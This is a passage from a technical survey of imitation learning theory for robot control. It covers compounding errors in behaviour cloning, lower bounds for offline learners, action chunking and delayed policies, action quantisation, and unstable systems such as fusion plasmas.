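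In a neural network the parameters are shared, so fitting the recorded actions also changes the slope in the direction of p. That change doesn't help either, because it has the same distribution on both systems.

There is good evidence that optimisers matter in practice. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned controllers for simulated walking robots under conditions chosen to make cloning easy. The main experiments used 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each, deterministic dynamics, and an imitator network that could represent the expert. The cloning loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward fluctuated widely, even between consecutive updates of the network.

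Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each update from a small random batch of data, caused the swings. The noise in the updates barely changes the predicted actions, but the feedback loop between policy and robot amplifies these small changes. Across 278 variations of the training set-up, changes of architecture and standard regularisers did not eliminate the swings. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced them but required more computing time. An exponential moving average of the network's weights, which gives recent versions more influence than old ones, reduced the swings in every set-up and never hurt performance. The swings persisted even when every update used fresh expert runs, so Block and colleagues attribute them to the optimiser rather than to a lack of information.

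This finding is compatible with the lower bound, which concerns the worst problem in a family, so two learners can still differ enormously on any one problem. On the challenging pair, a learner that always returns expert 1 does perfectly on system 1 and disastrously on system 2, and a learner that always returns expert 2 does the reverse. Averaging the weights would change neither result, because gradient descent never moves a in this example, so the average equals the starting value. The experiments also do not directly test the theorem, because the imitators received their previous action as an extra input and so were not Markovian in the sense used here.

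### A bad policy exists, or every learner fails

People often support the idea that imitation errors must compound with an example of one policy that imitates well and then performs badly. Two different claims are involved:

- **Some policy fails.** There is a problem, and a policy with small expert-distribution error on it, whose execution error is large.
- **Every learner fails.** For every learner that returns policies from a given class, there is a problem in the family on which its expected execution error is large.

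Block and colleagues prove that a policy can have low cloning loss and still fail. For any δ above zero, they construct a problem in which a small correction to the expert's policy, zero at the origin and δ-Lipschitz, causes a loss of reward that grows exponentially with H · δ, while the squared cloning loss is at most of order H · δ². But the same neighbourhood of the expert also contains policies that do not amplify errors, so a learner with a good rule for choosing among low-loss policies might succeed. Weight averaging may be such a rule on the walking robots.

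Simchowitz and colleagues show that every learner fails, whatever rule it uses to choose among simple policies. This is weaker than showing that every simple policy fails. On each problem in their family, the expert's own policy is simple and makes no error, but the learner cannot determine which expert it is copying.

### Inverse reinforcement learning without rollouts

Inverse methods usually run their current policy and adjust the inferred reward where the runs differ from the demonstrations, as *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes. Many versions try to match the expert under a whole set of rewards at once, by making the largest of these gaps small:

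gap for reward r = E[total r under the expert] − E[total r under the imitator]

We can estimate the first term from the demonstrations. The second term depends on which states the imitator reaches, and determining them requires either rollouts (runs of the imitator) or a model of the dynamics.

On the challenging pair, even a perfect guess at the expert's goal is not enough. Suppose the learner correctly infers that p should stay at zero, and that p has reached 0.1 while q is zero. The action that returns p to zero is u₁ = −0.12 on system 1 and u₁ = 0.095 on system 2, so the same goal requires actions of opposite sign. A learner that fits a model of the dynamics has the same problem. It needs the coefficient of p, which is 1.2 or −0.95, but cannot estimate it from the data because p = 0 in every recorded step.

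Some offline methods replace the imitator's true distribution of states with a stand-in that they can compute. In *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues examine one of these, energy-based distribution matching, which derives a distribution over states from the policy's own parameters. They point out that this distribution may be unrelated to the states the policy visits. In one of their examples, the system never leaves its starting state, yet the stand-in can spread its probability evenly over all states. In another, with two states, the training objective pushes a learner that already imitates the expert perfectly away from the expert's policy, even with unlimited demonstrations. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* nonetheless cites benchmarks on which the method beat inverse and adversarial alternatives, so it can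 do well on particular tasks without a general guarantee.

The best-known claim that a distribution-matching method beats cloning offline is about ValueDICE. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) gave a form of the matching objective that an algorithm could estimate without running the current policy. With one expert trajectory on simulated locomotion tasks, ValueDICE did well, while cloning usually failed to match the expert. With ten trajectories, cloning matched the expert too.

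Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, found this puzzling, because theory for problems with finitely many states and actions had already shown that cloning is close to the best possible offline method in the worst case. They pointed out that, offline, the ValueDICE objective involves only states the expert visited, so it does not constrain the policy in other states. For finite problems, they proved that cloning's solution is one of the optimal solutions when the objective excludes future rewards. They also proved that, given a single complete trajectory, it is the only optimal solution for a related objective that measures the mismatch by summing absolute differences in probability.

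Their experiments suggest that ValueDICE had outperformed cloning largely because it was regularised and cloning was not. ValueDICE performed poorly without its regulariser, and cloning with a little weight decay nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. The full ValueDICE objective, which does weigh future rewards, may also reduce to cloning, but this is still a conjecture.

Li and colleagues add that cloning has no compounding error on deterministic tasks if the trajectories are complete, because an imitator that starts from a recorded state never leaves the recorded path. This reasoning requires states and actions to repeat exactly, but when starting states are continuous, a new run almost never begins exactly where a recorded one did. The systems of Simchowitz and colleagues are also deterministic, and their lower bound applies to ValueDICE if it returns simple policies, whether or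 not it is equivalent to cloning.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) recovers rewards offline. It finds that every solution to its inverse problem also minimises the cloning objective, but a minimiser of the cloning objective need not solve the inverse problem. If the aim is only to imitate, cloning is the easier problem and requires no model of the dynamics.

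Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) obtained a stronger guarantee in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*. Their algorithm matches any expert to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² samples. They assume an environment in which, for every policy, the expected future reward is a linear function of certain features of the state and action. Simchowitz and colleagues do not make this assumption about their family, so the two results do not conflict.

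### Offline reinforcement learning and a cost that is always zero

An offline reinforcement learner also receives the cost of each recorded step. In the family of problems from Simchowitz and colleagues, every expert run has zero cost, so the cost labels add a column of zeros to the table above. The cost function is the same for every problem in the family.

The proof needs a single cost function that is zero on every expert run, so that a learner can't identify the system from either the labels or the function itself. If expert 1's runs had a cost of 0.01 per step and expert 2's had zero cost, a learner could identify the system from the labels. If all expert runs had zero cost but the cost function differed between the systems away from the recorded path, the labels wouldn't help, but a learner that knew the function could still tell the systems apart.

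Many offline methods are pessimistic, meaning they lower the estimated value of actions with little support in the data. This discourages a policy from trying untested actions in familiar states. At p = 0.1, however, the data support no action, so pessimism has no basis for choosing between u₁ = −0.12 and u₁ = 0.095. Pessimism could help by keeping the imitator on the recorded path, but small errors in estimating g have already pushed it off.

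Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, proved a related result for problems with finitely many states. When the data come purely from an optimal expert and no run can earn more than 1 in total, every offline learner has some problem on which it falls short by at least the order of

(number of states × H) / (number of recorded steps)

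where H is an effective horizon set by how strongly the problem discounts future rewards. Cloning achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so rewards cannot improve the worst case by much. The shortfall grows only in proportion to H, in contrast to the exponential growth with continuous actions.

### Information that separates the two systems

The argument no longer holds once the learner has data or knowledge that differ between the problems. For example, a learner that knows the dynamics f can reject every policy that fails to stabilise the system, although Simchowitz and colleagues note that the search may take a lot of computation.

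One step in a simulator can be enough to tell the two systems apart. If the learner starts at p = 0.1 and q = 0 and applies no action, the next p is 0.12 on system 1 and −0.095 on system 2. Asking the expert once about the same state would also identify the system, since the two experts' actions have opposite signs. The imitator produces this kind of evidence when it strays from the path, but a Markovian policy cannot use it because it has no memory.

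Offline data that include mistakes can supply the same evidence without interaction. If a clumsy operator once let p reach 0.1, the recorded next step would identify the system. According to *DexDICE* (2026), offline imitation methods often add such demonstrations to scarce expert data, because even poor behaviour carries information about how the system moves. Deliberately collecting different demonstrations relies on the same principle. Kumar and colleagues find that reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can beat cloning on expert data, especially in long tasks. Success with mixed data therefore does not contradict a lower bound for expert data alone.

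### Offline reinforcement learning has limits of its own

Broader data remove this obstacle, but three results show that offline reinforcement learning can still require exponential or otherwise prohibitive amounts of data. These results concern value functions, which give the expected future reward from a state and action under a policy, and they place no restriction on the form of the policy the learner returns.

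Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the value function of every policy is linear in d known features, and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. These conditions would make ordinary regression easy. Yet over H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant, which is about 10¹⁴ samples when d = 10 and H = 20. This is because the estimate at each step relies on estimates for the next, so the errors multiply. The same bound applies to finding a good policy, since a learner that must choose between a known reward and entering the hard problem has to know the hard problem's value. Earlier counterexamples had mostly shown that particular algorithms diverge, whereas this result covers every algorithm.

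The hard problems of Wang and colleagues have few states, so a better choice of data would solve them. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets a helper choose the best data in advance and gives the learner the exact reward and transition at each chosen point. Some problems with an unlimited horizon still require about (1/(1 − γ))^d points, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward relative to the same reward one step earlier. For γ = 0.9 and d = 10, this is about ten billion. The necessary information is in a region of feature space too small for a fixed dataset to cover. For some of these problems, however, a learner that can choose each new experiment based on earlier ones finds it easily.

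Poor coverage of the states is not a general explanation for that failure, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. In their problems, the data cover every state and action that any policy can reach, and the learner is told that the correct value function is one of two candidates. It still needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states and can be arbitrarily large. The dataset also contains states that no policy can reach, which create misleading patterns. When the data come only from actual policies, the number of samples needed can still grow with S or exponentially in other features of the problem.

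| Result | Data | Main assumption or restriction | Samples required, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Cover all feature directions | Every policy's value is linear in d features | (d/2)^H |
| Zanette | Best points fixed in advance, with exact feedback | The optimal policy's value is linear in d features | (1/(1 − γ))^d |
| Foster and colleagues | Cover all reachable states and actions | The value function is one of two candidates | S^(1/3) |
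| Simchowitz and colleagues | Expert runs without noise | Stable system, simple policy | 1.05^(Hk/s), for a fixed error below the cap |

None of these results implies another. The bounds of Wang and colleagues, Zanette, and Foster and colleagues hold even when the learner has much richer data than an expert provides, but they rely on problems designed to make values hard to estimate, which need not resemble a stable physical system. Simchowitz and colleagues study stable physical dynamics, but their bound for simple policies holds only when all the data come from the expert. They leave open how much suboptimal data an offline learner would need in a continuous control system.

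## Action chunks and discretised actions: guarantees and their conditions

Chunked policies are not Markovian, so the lower bound for simple policies does not cover them. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) proved that switching to chunked policies is enough to keep execution error from compounding if the system is open-loop stable and the chunks meet two further conditions. The demonstrations stay the same, and any training method works if it fits them well.

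### Each chunk as an imagined run

In this analysis, a chunked policy consists of a one-step policy π̂ and a model f̂ of the dynamics. After observing a state, it simulates π̂ acting on f̂ for k steps and outputs the k resulting actions. A neural network that outputs a whole chunk at once need not contain an explicit model, but the theorem assumes that some pair (π̂, f̂) would produce the same chunks.

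The guarantee has three conditions:

- The true system f is open-loop stable, with constants C and ρ.
- The policy π̂ is L-Lipschitz, and its simulated system f̂ is stable under it, with the same C and ρ.
- The robot plays chunks of more than log(1/ρ)⁻¹ · log(poly(L, C)) actions, where poly(L, C) is a fixed polynomial in L and C.

The imitator only has to stabilise its model f̂, which does not have to resemble f. To see why this is enough, suppose two runs of the true system are a distance d apart when a chunk begins.

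1. In the imitator's simulation, the two runs approach each other. After s simulated steps they are at most Cρ^s · d apart.
2. Since π̂ is L-Lipschitz, the two action sequences differ by at most LCρ^s · d at step s.
3. The true system receives these two sequences as fixed inputs. Open-loop stability shrinks the original gap to at most Cρ^k · d by the end of the chunk. A difference between the actions at step s contributes at most C · ρ^(k−1−s) · LCρ^s · d, which equals LC²ρ^(k−1) · d for every s.
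4. There are k such contributions, so the gap at the end of the chunk is at most (1 + L)C² · k · ρ^(k−1) · d.

The factor k grows linearly with the chunk's length, but ρ^(k−1) shrinks exponentially. For a long enough chunk, the expression is smaller than d, so the two runs get closer with each chunk.

The challenging pair from the lower bound illustrates this. Suppose the true system is system 1, but the learner wrongly selects system 2 and expert 2. In its simulation, p vanishes after one step and q is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. Its chunk therefore starts with u₁ = 0.95p − 0.3q and continues with −0.3 · 0.6q, −0.3 · 0.36q and so on, while u₂ stays at zero. When p = 0, these are the expert's actions, so the wrong guess fits the demonstrations perfectly.

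If p is slightly off zero, the first action more than doubles it. A one-step policy would repeat this at every step, but the rest of the chunked policy's actions are chosen as if p were zero, and system 1, which is stable when left alone, brings p back toward zero. Within a long chunk, p peaks at about 3.1 times its starting value after seven steps and then decays.

| Actions played per observation | Change in p over one chunk | Change in p over 100 steps |
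|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.15 | × 10³³ |
| 10 | × 2.98 | × 56,000 |
| 20 | × 1.87 | × 23 |
| 25 | × 1.35 | × 3.3 |
| 50 | × 0.19 | × 0.03 |

If the learner mistakes system 1 for system 2, p shrinks when chunks have at least 30 actions. The opposite mistake requires only 17 actions per chunk, so a learner that plays 30 actions at a time is safe whichever system it guesses.

### How long a chunk has to be

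The required chunk length depends mainly on ρ, through the factor 1/log(1/ρ). The table shows the shortest chunk for which the formula in step 4, with L = C = 1, guarantees a smaller gap.

| ρ | 1/log(1/ρ) | Shortest chunk | Duration at fifty steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 5 | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 44 | 0.9 seconds |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 726 | 14.5 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues set a slightly stricter requirement, that gaps shrink by the factor √ρ per step, which more than doubles these lengths. The other constants affect the length much less because they appear inside a logarithm. With ρ = 0.9, raising L from 1 to 10 lengthens the shortest chunk only from 44 to 64.

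Zhang and colleagues describe the required chunks as short, which is true for a system that damps disturbances quickly. But for ρ = 0.99, a robot would have to act without new observations for almost 15 seconds, which is too long for most tasks. These lengths are sufficient, but shorter chunks may work on a particular system, as the example with 17 actions shows.

### From stability to a bound on error

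Once the chunked policy stabilises the true system, the bound on its error follows in one step. We can treat the expert's run as a run of the imitator in which someone has disturbed the actions. At each step the disturbance is the difference between the expert's action and the action in the imitator's chunk, computed at a state the expert visited. Since disturbances fade, the squared distances between the states of the two runs add up to at most

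(C̃/(1 − √ρ))² × (sum of the squared disturbances)

where C̃ is the stability constant of the chunked system. Adding the distances between the actions changes the constant but not the form. Squared trajectory error is thus at most a constant times squared expert-distribution error, and the constant does not depend on H.

It can still be large when ρ is close to 1. The term 1/(1 − √ρ) is about 19.5 for ρ = 0.9 and 199.5 for ρ = 0.99, so its square is about 380 and 40,000 respectively. C̃ also grows as ρ approaches 1.

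For chunks, expert-distribution error includes errors on actions that the imitator predicts from a state up to k − 1 steps old. If the system and the expert are both deterministic, that state determines all later actions, so simulating the expert's policy on the true dynamics would in principle give chunks with zero error at any length. Random disturbances make later actions in a chunk harder to predict, and the theorem does not quantify this effect.

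### Why predicting a chunk is not enough

Many robots predict a long chunk, execute only the first action, and then predict again. This does not help, because the first action of the chunk is π̂(x), the action of the one-step policy. Training on whole chunks may still give a network better internal features, but the executed policy is Markovian, and the lower bound covers it if it is also smooth. The theorem also does not apply directly to Zhao and colleagues' averaging of overlapping chunks, because that method uses a new observation at every step.

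Long chunks are not enough either if the actions inside them do not settle. Suppose the system is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), and the imitator observes x and then holds the action u = 0.2x for ten steps. A gap between two runs grows by a factor of 1.65 per chunk, and longer chunks bring this factor closer to 2. The imitator's actions depend as strongly on the old observation at the end of the chunk as at the beginning, whereas in a stable simulation this dependence would fade.

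This second condition is the hardest to check in practice. Ordinary training on recorded actions does not enforce it, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network's architecture may favour chunks that look like stable simulations, or that a planner could produce them explicitly. The first condition, open-loop stability, depends on the robot and its low-level controllers.

### Chunks when disturbances do not die out

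*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies chunking under weaker assumptions. The paper assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and 1-Lipschitz in the state and in the action, so the gap between two runs that take the same actions cannot grow, but it does not have to shrink. The imitator and the reward are also assumed to be 1-Lipschitz.

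They first show how badly a one-step policy can do. The state is a point in the plane, and the next state is the current state plus the action. The expert moves up one unit at every step, and the reward falls with sideways distance from the expert's path. The imitator also moves up but adds a sideways push equal to ε plus its distance from the nearest state the expert visits. On the expert's path, its action is off by only ε per step. When it acts alone, its sideways distance from the path grows from ε to 3ε to 7ε, and is (2^t − 1)ε after t steps. Its total loss of reward over H steps is of order 2^H · ε.

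This theorem is about one bad policy. An imitator that instead pushed sideways by exactly ε in every state would match the expert equally well on the demonstrations but be only tε off course after t steps. A learner might well return that policy. The theorem therefore shows that a low-loss policy can fail, as Block and colleagues' example does, but unlike the lower bound, it doesn't apply to every learner.

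With chunks of k actions, the worst case improves. If the imitator is off by d when it observes the state, each of its next k actions can be off by d + ε. None of these errors wears off, so by the end of the chunk it can be off by (k + 1)d + kε. A task of H steps contains H/k chunks, which gives a loss of at most the order of

(k + 1)^(H/k) · ε

provided that every action in the chunk is accurate to within ε on the expert's runs. Lazzati and colleagues show that a chunked version of their bad imitator reaches this rate, so the bound is tight for chunks.

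They then prove the same bound for delayed policies, which choose an action at every step, but from an observation k steps old. Here the gap obeys

gap(t+1) ≤ gap(t) + gap(t−k) + ε

A delayed policy makes as many decisions as a one-step policy, so a smaller number of decisions cannot explain the improvement. Lazzati and colleagues attribute it to the age of the observations: an earlier state has had less time to drift away from the expert's path. They add that their bound for delayed policies is loose, because a delay of k steps corresponds roughly to chunks of 2k. Solving the recursion exactly confirms this. For H = 100, the largest possible gaps, as multiples of ε, are:

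| k | Chunks of k actions | Delay of k steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 50 | 2,600 | 1,325 |

The k = 1 row for chunks is the ordinary one-step policy. Chunks of ten reduce the bound by twenty orders of magnitude, but it is still far too weak to be useful, allowing a gap of 26,000 even when ε is one in a million. The bound's growth becomes polynomial in H only when chunks span a fixed share of the task, such as half.

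For a fixed k, Lazzati and colleagues find exponential growth, whereas Zhang and colleagues find none. The results are compatible because they concern different systems. In Lazzati and colleagues' system, the next state is the state plus the action, so two runs that receive the same actions stay the same distance apart. This corresponds to ρ = 1, where log(1/ρ) is zero and no finite chunk length meets Zhang and colleagues' threshold. The bad chunked imitator also repeats the same error in all k actions, like the imitator above that held u = 0.2x, so it violates their second condition too.

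Lazzati and colleagues mention a case closer to Zhang and colleagues' setting, in which each action is a target position that the robot reaches almost at once. The next state is then approximately the action itself, and old errors disappear unless the policy reintroduces them. In this case, the worst-case loss is of order H² · ε for a one-step policy and H²/k · ε for chunks or delays. Chunks of ten would reduce the loss tenfold, which is useful but not an exponential improvement.

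Delays can also rescue the challenging pair. With either guess about the system, a policy with a delay of m steps, where m is at least 1, chooses

u₁(t) = −0.3 · 0.6^m · q(t−m), u₂(t) = 0

This reproduces the expert's actions exactly when p = 0. It is always stable on system 2. On system 1 it is stable for delays of five steps or more, because it cancels the influence of an old q and leaves the current link between q and p almost intact. More generally, under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about f, f̂ and π̂, a delayed policy is stable whenever LC²ρ^m is less than 1 − ρ, by the same kind of argument as for chunks. With L = C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a delay of 22 steps is enough.

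Theory alone therefore gives little reason to prefer action chunking to delayed policies. On robot benchmarks, delayed policies perform as well as chunking on some tasks and worse on others, so chunking seems to have benefits that neither theory describes.

### Turning continuous actions into tokens

Another way to change the policy class is to make the actions discrete. Many robot policies built on language-model architectures divide each action coordinate into bins and predict a bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. Errors compound far less severely in problems with discrete actions, so one might hope that binning would extend the guarantees for those problems to continuous control.

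*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses this step, which engineers call quantisation. A quantiser replaces each action u with a nearby action q(u) from a finite list. Its error ε_q is the largest distance between u and q(u) for a binning quantiser, or the average distance over the expert's runs for one that a network learns from data.

Quantisation solves one statistical problem. A policy with a continuous probability density gives zero probability to any single action, including the one a deterministic expert takes, so guarantees based on matching the expert's exact action are vacuous. With a finite list of actions, the policy can give the right one a positive probability. But the imitator can then differ from the expert by up to ε_q even with unlimited data. Cao and Xie study when this error stays under control.

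Their first condition resembles open-loop stability, extended to random systems by comparing two runs that experience the same random disturbances.

The second condition is total variation continuity, a strong kind of smoothness. It requires that if the policy's random choices in two nearby states are paired so that the actions coincide as often as possible, the probability that they differ is small. For example, a policy with a 1-Lipschitz mean and bell-shaped noise of width 0.1 can be paired so that its actions in states 0.01 apart are identical at least 93% of the time.

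An imitator of this kind that has drifted slightly off course will usually act as if it were still on the expert's path. A Lipschitz policy may instead react to every small deviation, and Cao and Xie give a linear example in which these reactions make the error grow exponentially. Total variation continuity thus has a similar effect to a chunk, because both stop the imitator from responding to its own small errors.

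For a randomised expert, suppose both conditions hold, with a probability of differing that grows in proportion to the distance between states. Suppose also that the policy class Π is finite and contains the quantised expert. With probability at least 1 − δ, cloning then has an execution error of at most the order of

H · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H² · ε_q

The first term matches the known rate for cloning a randomised expert without quantisation. The second arises because at every step the imitator has a chance of order ε_q of choosing a different action. Over the whole task the probability of at least one such mistake is of order H · ε_q, and a mistake can reduce the total reward by up to H. Neither term grows exponentially, but the second can still be too large for the bound to be useful. With 256 bins between −1 and 1, ε_q is about 0.004. For a one-minute task with H = 3,000, H² · ε_q is about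 35,000, more than ten times the largest possible total reward.

This result is consistent with the lower bound, even though a policy with a smooth mean and fixed bell-shaped noise is simple and satisfies total variation continuity. When the expert is deterministic, noise of width σ is itself an error of about σ at every step. The policy's sensitivity to the state, measured in total variation, is proportional to 1/σ. Cao and Xie's bound depends on the product of these two quantities, so reducing the noise does not make the bound smaller.

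### Deterministic experts and coarse bins

The expert in the lower bound and its quantised version are both deterministic. Such policies cannot satisfy total variation continuity in a useful way, because their action either stays the same or changes with certainty. Cao and Xie therefore use a relaxed condition that ignores differences of up to a few times ε_q. With bins, the first term of the error bound improves to H · log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the quantisation term can grow only linearly with H. But this requires an expert that reacts weakly to the state, with a Lipschitz constant less than 1/Γ, where Γ is the factor by which the system can amplify a lasting difference in actions.

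This restriction is severe. The system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) has Γ = 10, so the expert's Lipschitz constant must be below 0.1. No policy with a constant that small can destabilise this system, whether or not its actions are binned. If the expert's constant is larger, binning gives a bound of order H², which exceeds the largest possible total reward and so guarantees nothing.

Suppose the imitator on this system uses u = 0.2x, rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.01. If x starts below 0.025, the action rounds to zero and the system returns to rest. If x starts at 0.026, the action rounds to 0.01, the next x is 0.033, and x keeps growing. The bins protect the imitator only from errors below a threshold, and finer bins lower that threshold along with ε_q. Rounding therefore does not make this policy safe, although the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues does not formally cover rounded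 policies, because they are discontinuous.

Learned quantisers carry a further risk because they can be accurate in the states the expert usually visits but jump in other states, which the imitator reaches through small errors. Cao and Xie construct a stable deterministic system, a Lipschitz expert and a learned quantiser whose average error on the expert's runs is of order ε_q, yet the quantised expert loses a fixed share of the reward at every step, however small ε_q is and even with unlimited data. With Gaussian noise in the dynamics, the loss per step can still be of order 1/|log ε_q|, or about 0.07 when ε_q is one in a million. Bins avoid this failure because their error is small everywhere.

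### Playing the whole run without looking

Cao and Xie also propose a method that needs no smoothness at all. The learner fits a model of how the state responds to quantised actions, simulates an entire run from the starting state, and plays the resulting actions without observing the system again. If the dynamics are stable, and the policy class and the model class M contain the right answers, the execution error is at most the order of

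H · ( √((log(|Π|/δ) + log(|M|/δ))/n) + ε_q )

In effect, this is a single chunk of length H. In the earlier example with 256 bins, the quantisation term falls from about 35,000 to about 12. However, the model has to predict thousands of steps ahead, and the term log|M| may add a further dependence on H. Cao and Xie suggest simulating shorter stretches, similar to action chunking, but leave the analysis to future work.

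They also prove lower bounds for every learner of a certain kind. For deterministic experts, the execution error on some stable problem is at least of the order of H · (1/n + ε_q). For randomised experts that need not be optimal, it is at least of the order of H · (1/√n + ε_q) with probability at least 1/8. The bound for the model-based method matches the quantisation term, H · ε_q, while the bound for ordinary cloning contains H² · ε_q, which is larger by a factor of H.

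These lower bounds apply only to learners that build their policy for each time step from data recorded up to that step. Most cloning algorithms train one network on all time steps together, so the bounds do not cover them, and they might do better.

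## Unstable systems: no policy class suffices, but different demonstrations can

Action chunks work because the system itself damps disturbances while the imitator is not looking. A bicycle or a walking robot does the opposite, and without corrections a slight tilt becomes a fall. A scalar system with this property is

x(t+1) = 4x(t) + u(t)

If two runs use the same fixed action sequence, a gap of 0.001 between their states grows to more than 1 after five steps. But an expert that plays u = −4x returns the state to zero in a single step. The system is therefore closed-loop stable with this expert but not open-loop stable.

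For systems of this kind, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound, their Theorem 4, that places no restriction on the policy class. As in their bound for stable systems, an unknown function of k variables with s bounded derivatives limits the accuracy of learning to ε = n^(−s/k). The state has d coordinates, where d is at least k. For every n, and every H between 2 and ½e^(d/8), two statements hold:

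- Some learner has an expected expert-distribution error of at most C₁ · ε on every problem in the family.
- For every non-interactive learner, there is a problem in the family on which its expected execution error is at least C₂ · min(2^H · ε, 1).

The second statement covers policies that are random or discontinuous, change with time, or use the whole history of states and actions. This includes chunked, delayed and diffusion policies. The cap for stable systems shrank as the policy's slopes grew, but here it is constant, so making the policy steeper no longer weakens the bound. The large errors also occur with at least a fixed probability.

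Each step doubles the guaranteed error. With k = s = 2, a learner therefore needs twice as many demonstrations for each additional step. At fifty steps a second, one more second multiplies that number by about 10¹⁵.

### Why one dimension is not enough

In the proof, the imitator's first action contains a small error in the unknown function, which leaves the state slightly away from where the expert would be. Write x for this deviation. From then on it follows

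x(t+1) = G · O(t) · x(t) + u(t)

where G is a growth factor above 1 and O(t) is a rotation, which turns x without changing its length. Every step has its own rotation, unrelated to the others. The expert acts as if it knew them all and plays −G · O(t) · x(t), which cancels the deviation exactly. On the expert's own runs, x is zero after the first step, so the demonstrations contain no information about the rotations.

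Take G = 4. The imitator has to choose u(t) without knowing which way the deviation is about to turn. Even if it picks the best possible length for its action, the deviation at least doubles unless the action points within 30 degrees of the exactly opposite direction. All directions are equally likely, so the imitator can only hope to be lucky:

| Coordinates | Chance of pointing within 30 degrees |
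|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | about 1 in 15 |
| 64 | less than 1 in 10 billion |

Memory doesn't help, because what the imitator learns about one rotation tells it nothing about the next.

In one dimension, the only choices are to keep the sign of x or flip it, which an imitator can exploit. If the sign is the same at every step, a policy with memory can infer it from the first two states and cancel the deviation from then on. If the sign changes unpredictably, the imitator can guess, choosing 4x or −4x with equal probability. A correct guess sends the deviation to zero permanently, and a wrong one multiplies it by eight. After 20 steps, the chance that every guess was wrong is about one in a million. Since each step's cost cannot exceed 1, an initial error of one in a million leads to an average cost of at most about 0.01 at any later step. Simchowitz and colleagues call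 this strategy the benevolent gambler's ruin. It still loses accuracy, but far less than exponential growth would imply.

Each step gives the imitator another chance at such a lucky guess, and the condition H ≤ ½e^(d/8) keeps the total chance below one half, as the proof requires. With 32 coordinates the condition allows 27 steps, but with 64 it allows about 1,490, or half a minute at fifty steps a second. The constants are not tight, and a more detailed version of the theorem, with G = 4, allows about 4,000 steps with 32 coordinates. But Simchowitz and colleagues suspect that the number of coordinates has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of H.

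Working in many dimensions also lets the proof use a system whose rule stays fixed over time. A rule that changed at every step would be an odd model of a physical machine, so the final construction instead sends the expert through a sequence of small, separate regions, each with its own rotation. The number of such regions that fit inside a ball grows exponentially with the dimension d.

Most machines are much more predictable than the systems in this family. A drone with an unknown payload has a few unknown numbers that stay the same throughout the flight, and a policy with memory could estimate them within a few steps, as in the example with one fixed sign. The proof is also weak for mild instabilities. With G = 1.1, which guarantees growth of about 5% a step, it would need about 1,840 coordinates to cover 1,000 steps. The theorem rules out a guarantee for unstable systems in general,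 but not for narrower families.

### A plasma that amplifies small errors

The plasma in nuclear fusion is a physical example of an unstable system with very many coordinates. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) studies a standard one-dimensional model of a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The state is the distribution of the particles over position and velocity. Two streams of particles flow through each other in opposite directions, and a slight ripple in their density creates an electric field that makes the ripple grow exponentially. The expert applies an external field that exactly cancels the plasma's own. The particles then drift freely, and because they move at different speeds, the ripple smears out and the field decays exponentially.

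To compute this field, the expert needs the particle density at every position. Instruments in a real reactor measure much less, so the imitator has to work from a limited history of readings, such as the density at a few points.

Xia and colleagues prove only that one bad clone exists, though they describe exponential compounding as inevitable for behaviour cloning. In their construction, the demonstrations contain ripples of a single wavelength. The clone cancels the field at that wavelength, as the expert does, but adds a constant push of size ε at a second wavelength and doesn't respond to ripples there. Its error on the expert's runs is only ε. When it acts alone, the field at the second wavelength grows like e^(0.257t), doubling every 2.7 units of time, until it reaches a size that doesn't depend on ε. Making ε ten times smaller delays that point by only nine units of time.

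A clone that cancelled both wavelengths would have done well, and the theorem does not rule out a learner that returns it. Like the bad policy that Block and colleagues constructed, the result therefore does not limit every learner, whereas Theorem 4 does.

Xia and colleagues propose an interactive remedy modelled on DAgger. Suppose the imitator's control stays close to the expert's on the imitator's own runs, with an error of ε after an adjustment for the desired confidence. If its control field also varies smoothly in space, the electric field stays below

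C₁e^(−C₂t) + C₁√ε · (1 + t)⁹

for a time of order ε^(−2/9). This growth is polynomial, but the ninth power makes the bound very loose. With all constants set to one and ε at one in a million, it exceeds 1 after 1.2 units of time. An error of the same size growing like e^(0.257t) would take about 54 units to get there. The guarantee also assumes that training has already made ε small, and how many rounds or trajectories this takes is still an open question.

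The simulations are more encouraging. The imitator received the last 50 readings from four density sensors and controlled eight components of the external field. Xia and colleagues compared three versions: a clone trained on 400 expert trajectories, a clone trained on 1,200, and the smaller clone after one round of DAgger, which added 800 trajectories. In ten test runs with random starting ripples, both clones eventually lost control of the plasma, though the one with more data did so later. The DAgger version kept the electric energy much lower for much longer with the same total of 1,200 trajectories, so the source of the extra data mattered more than the amount.

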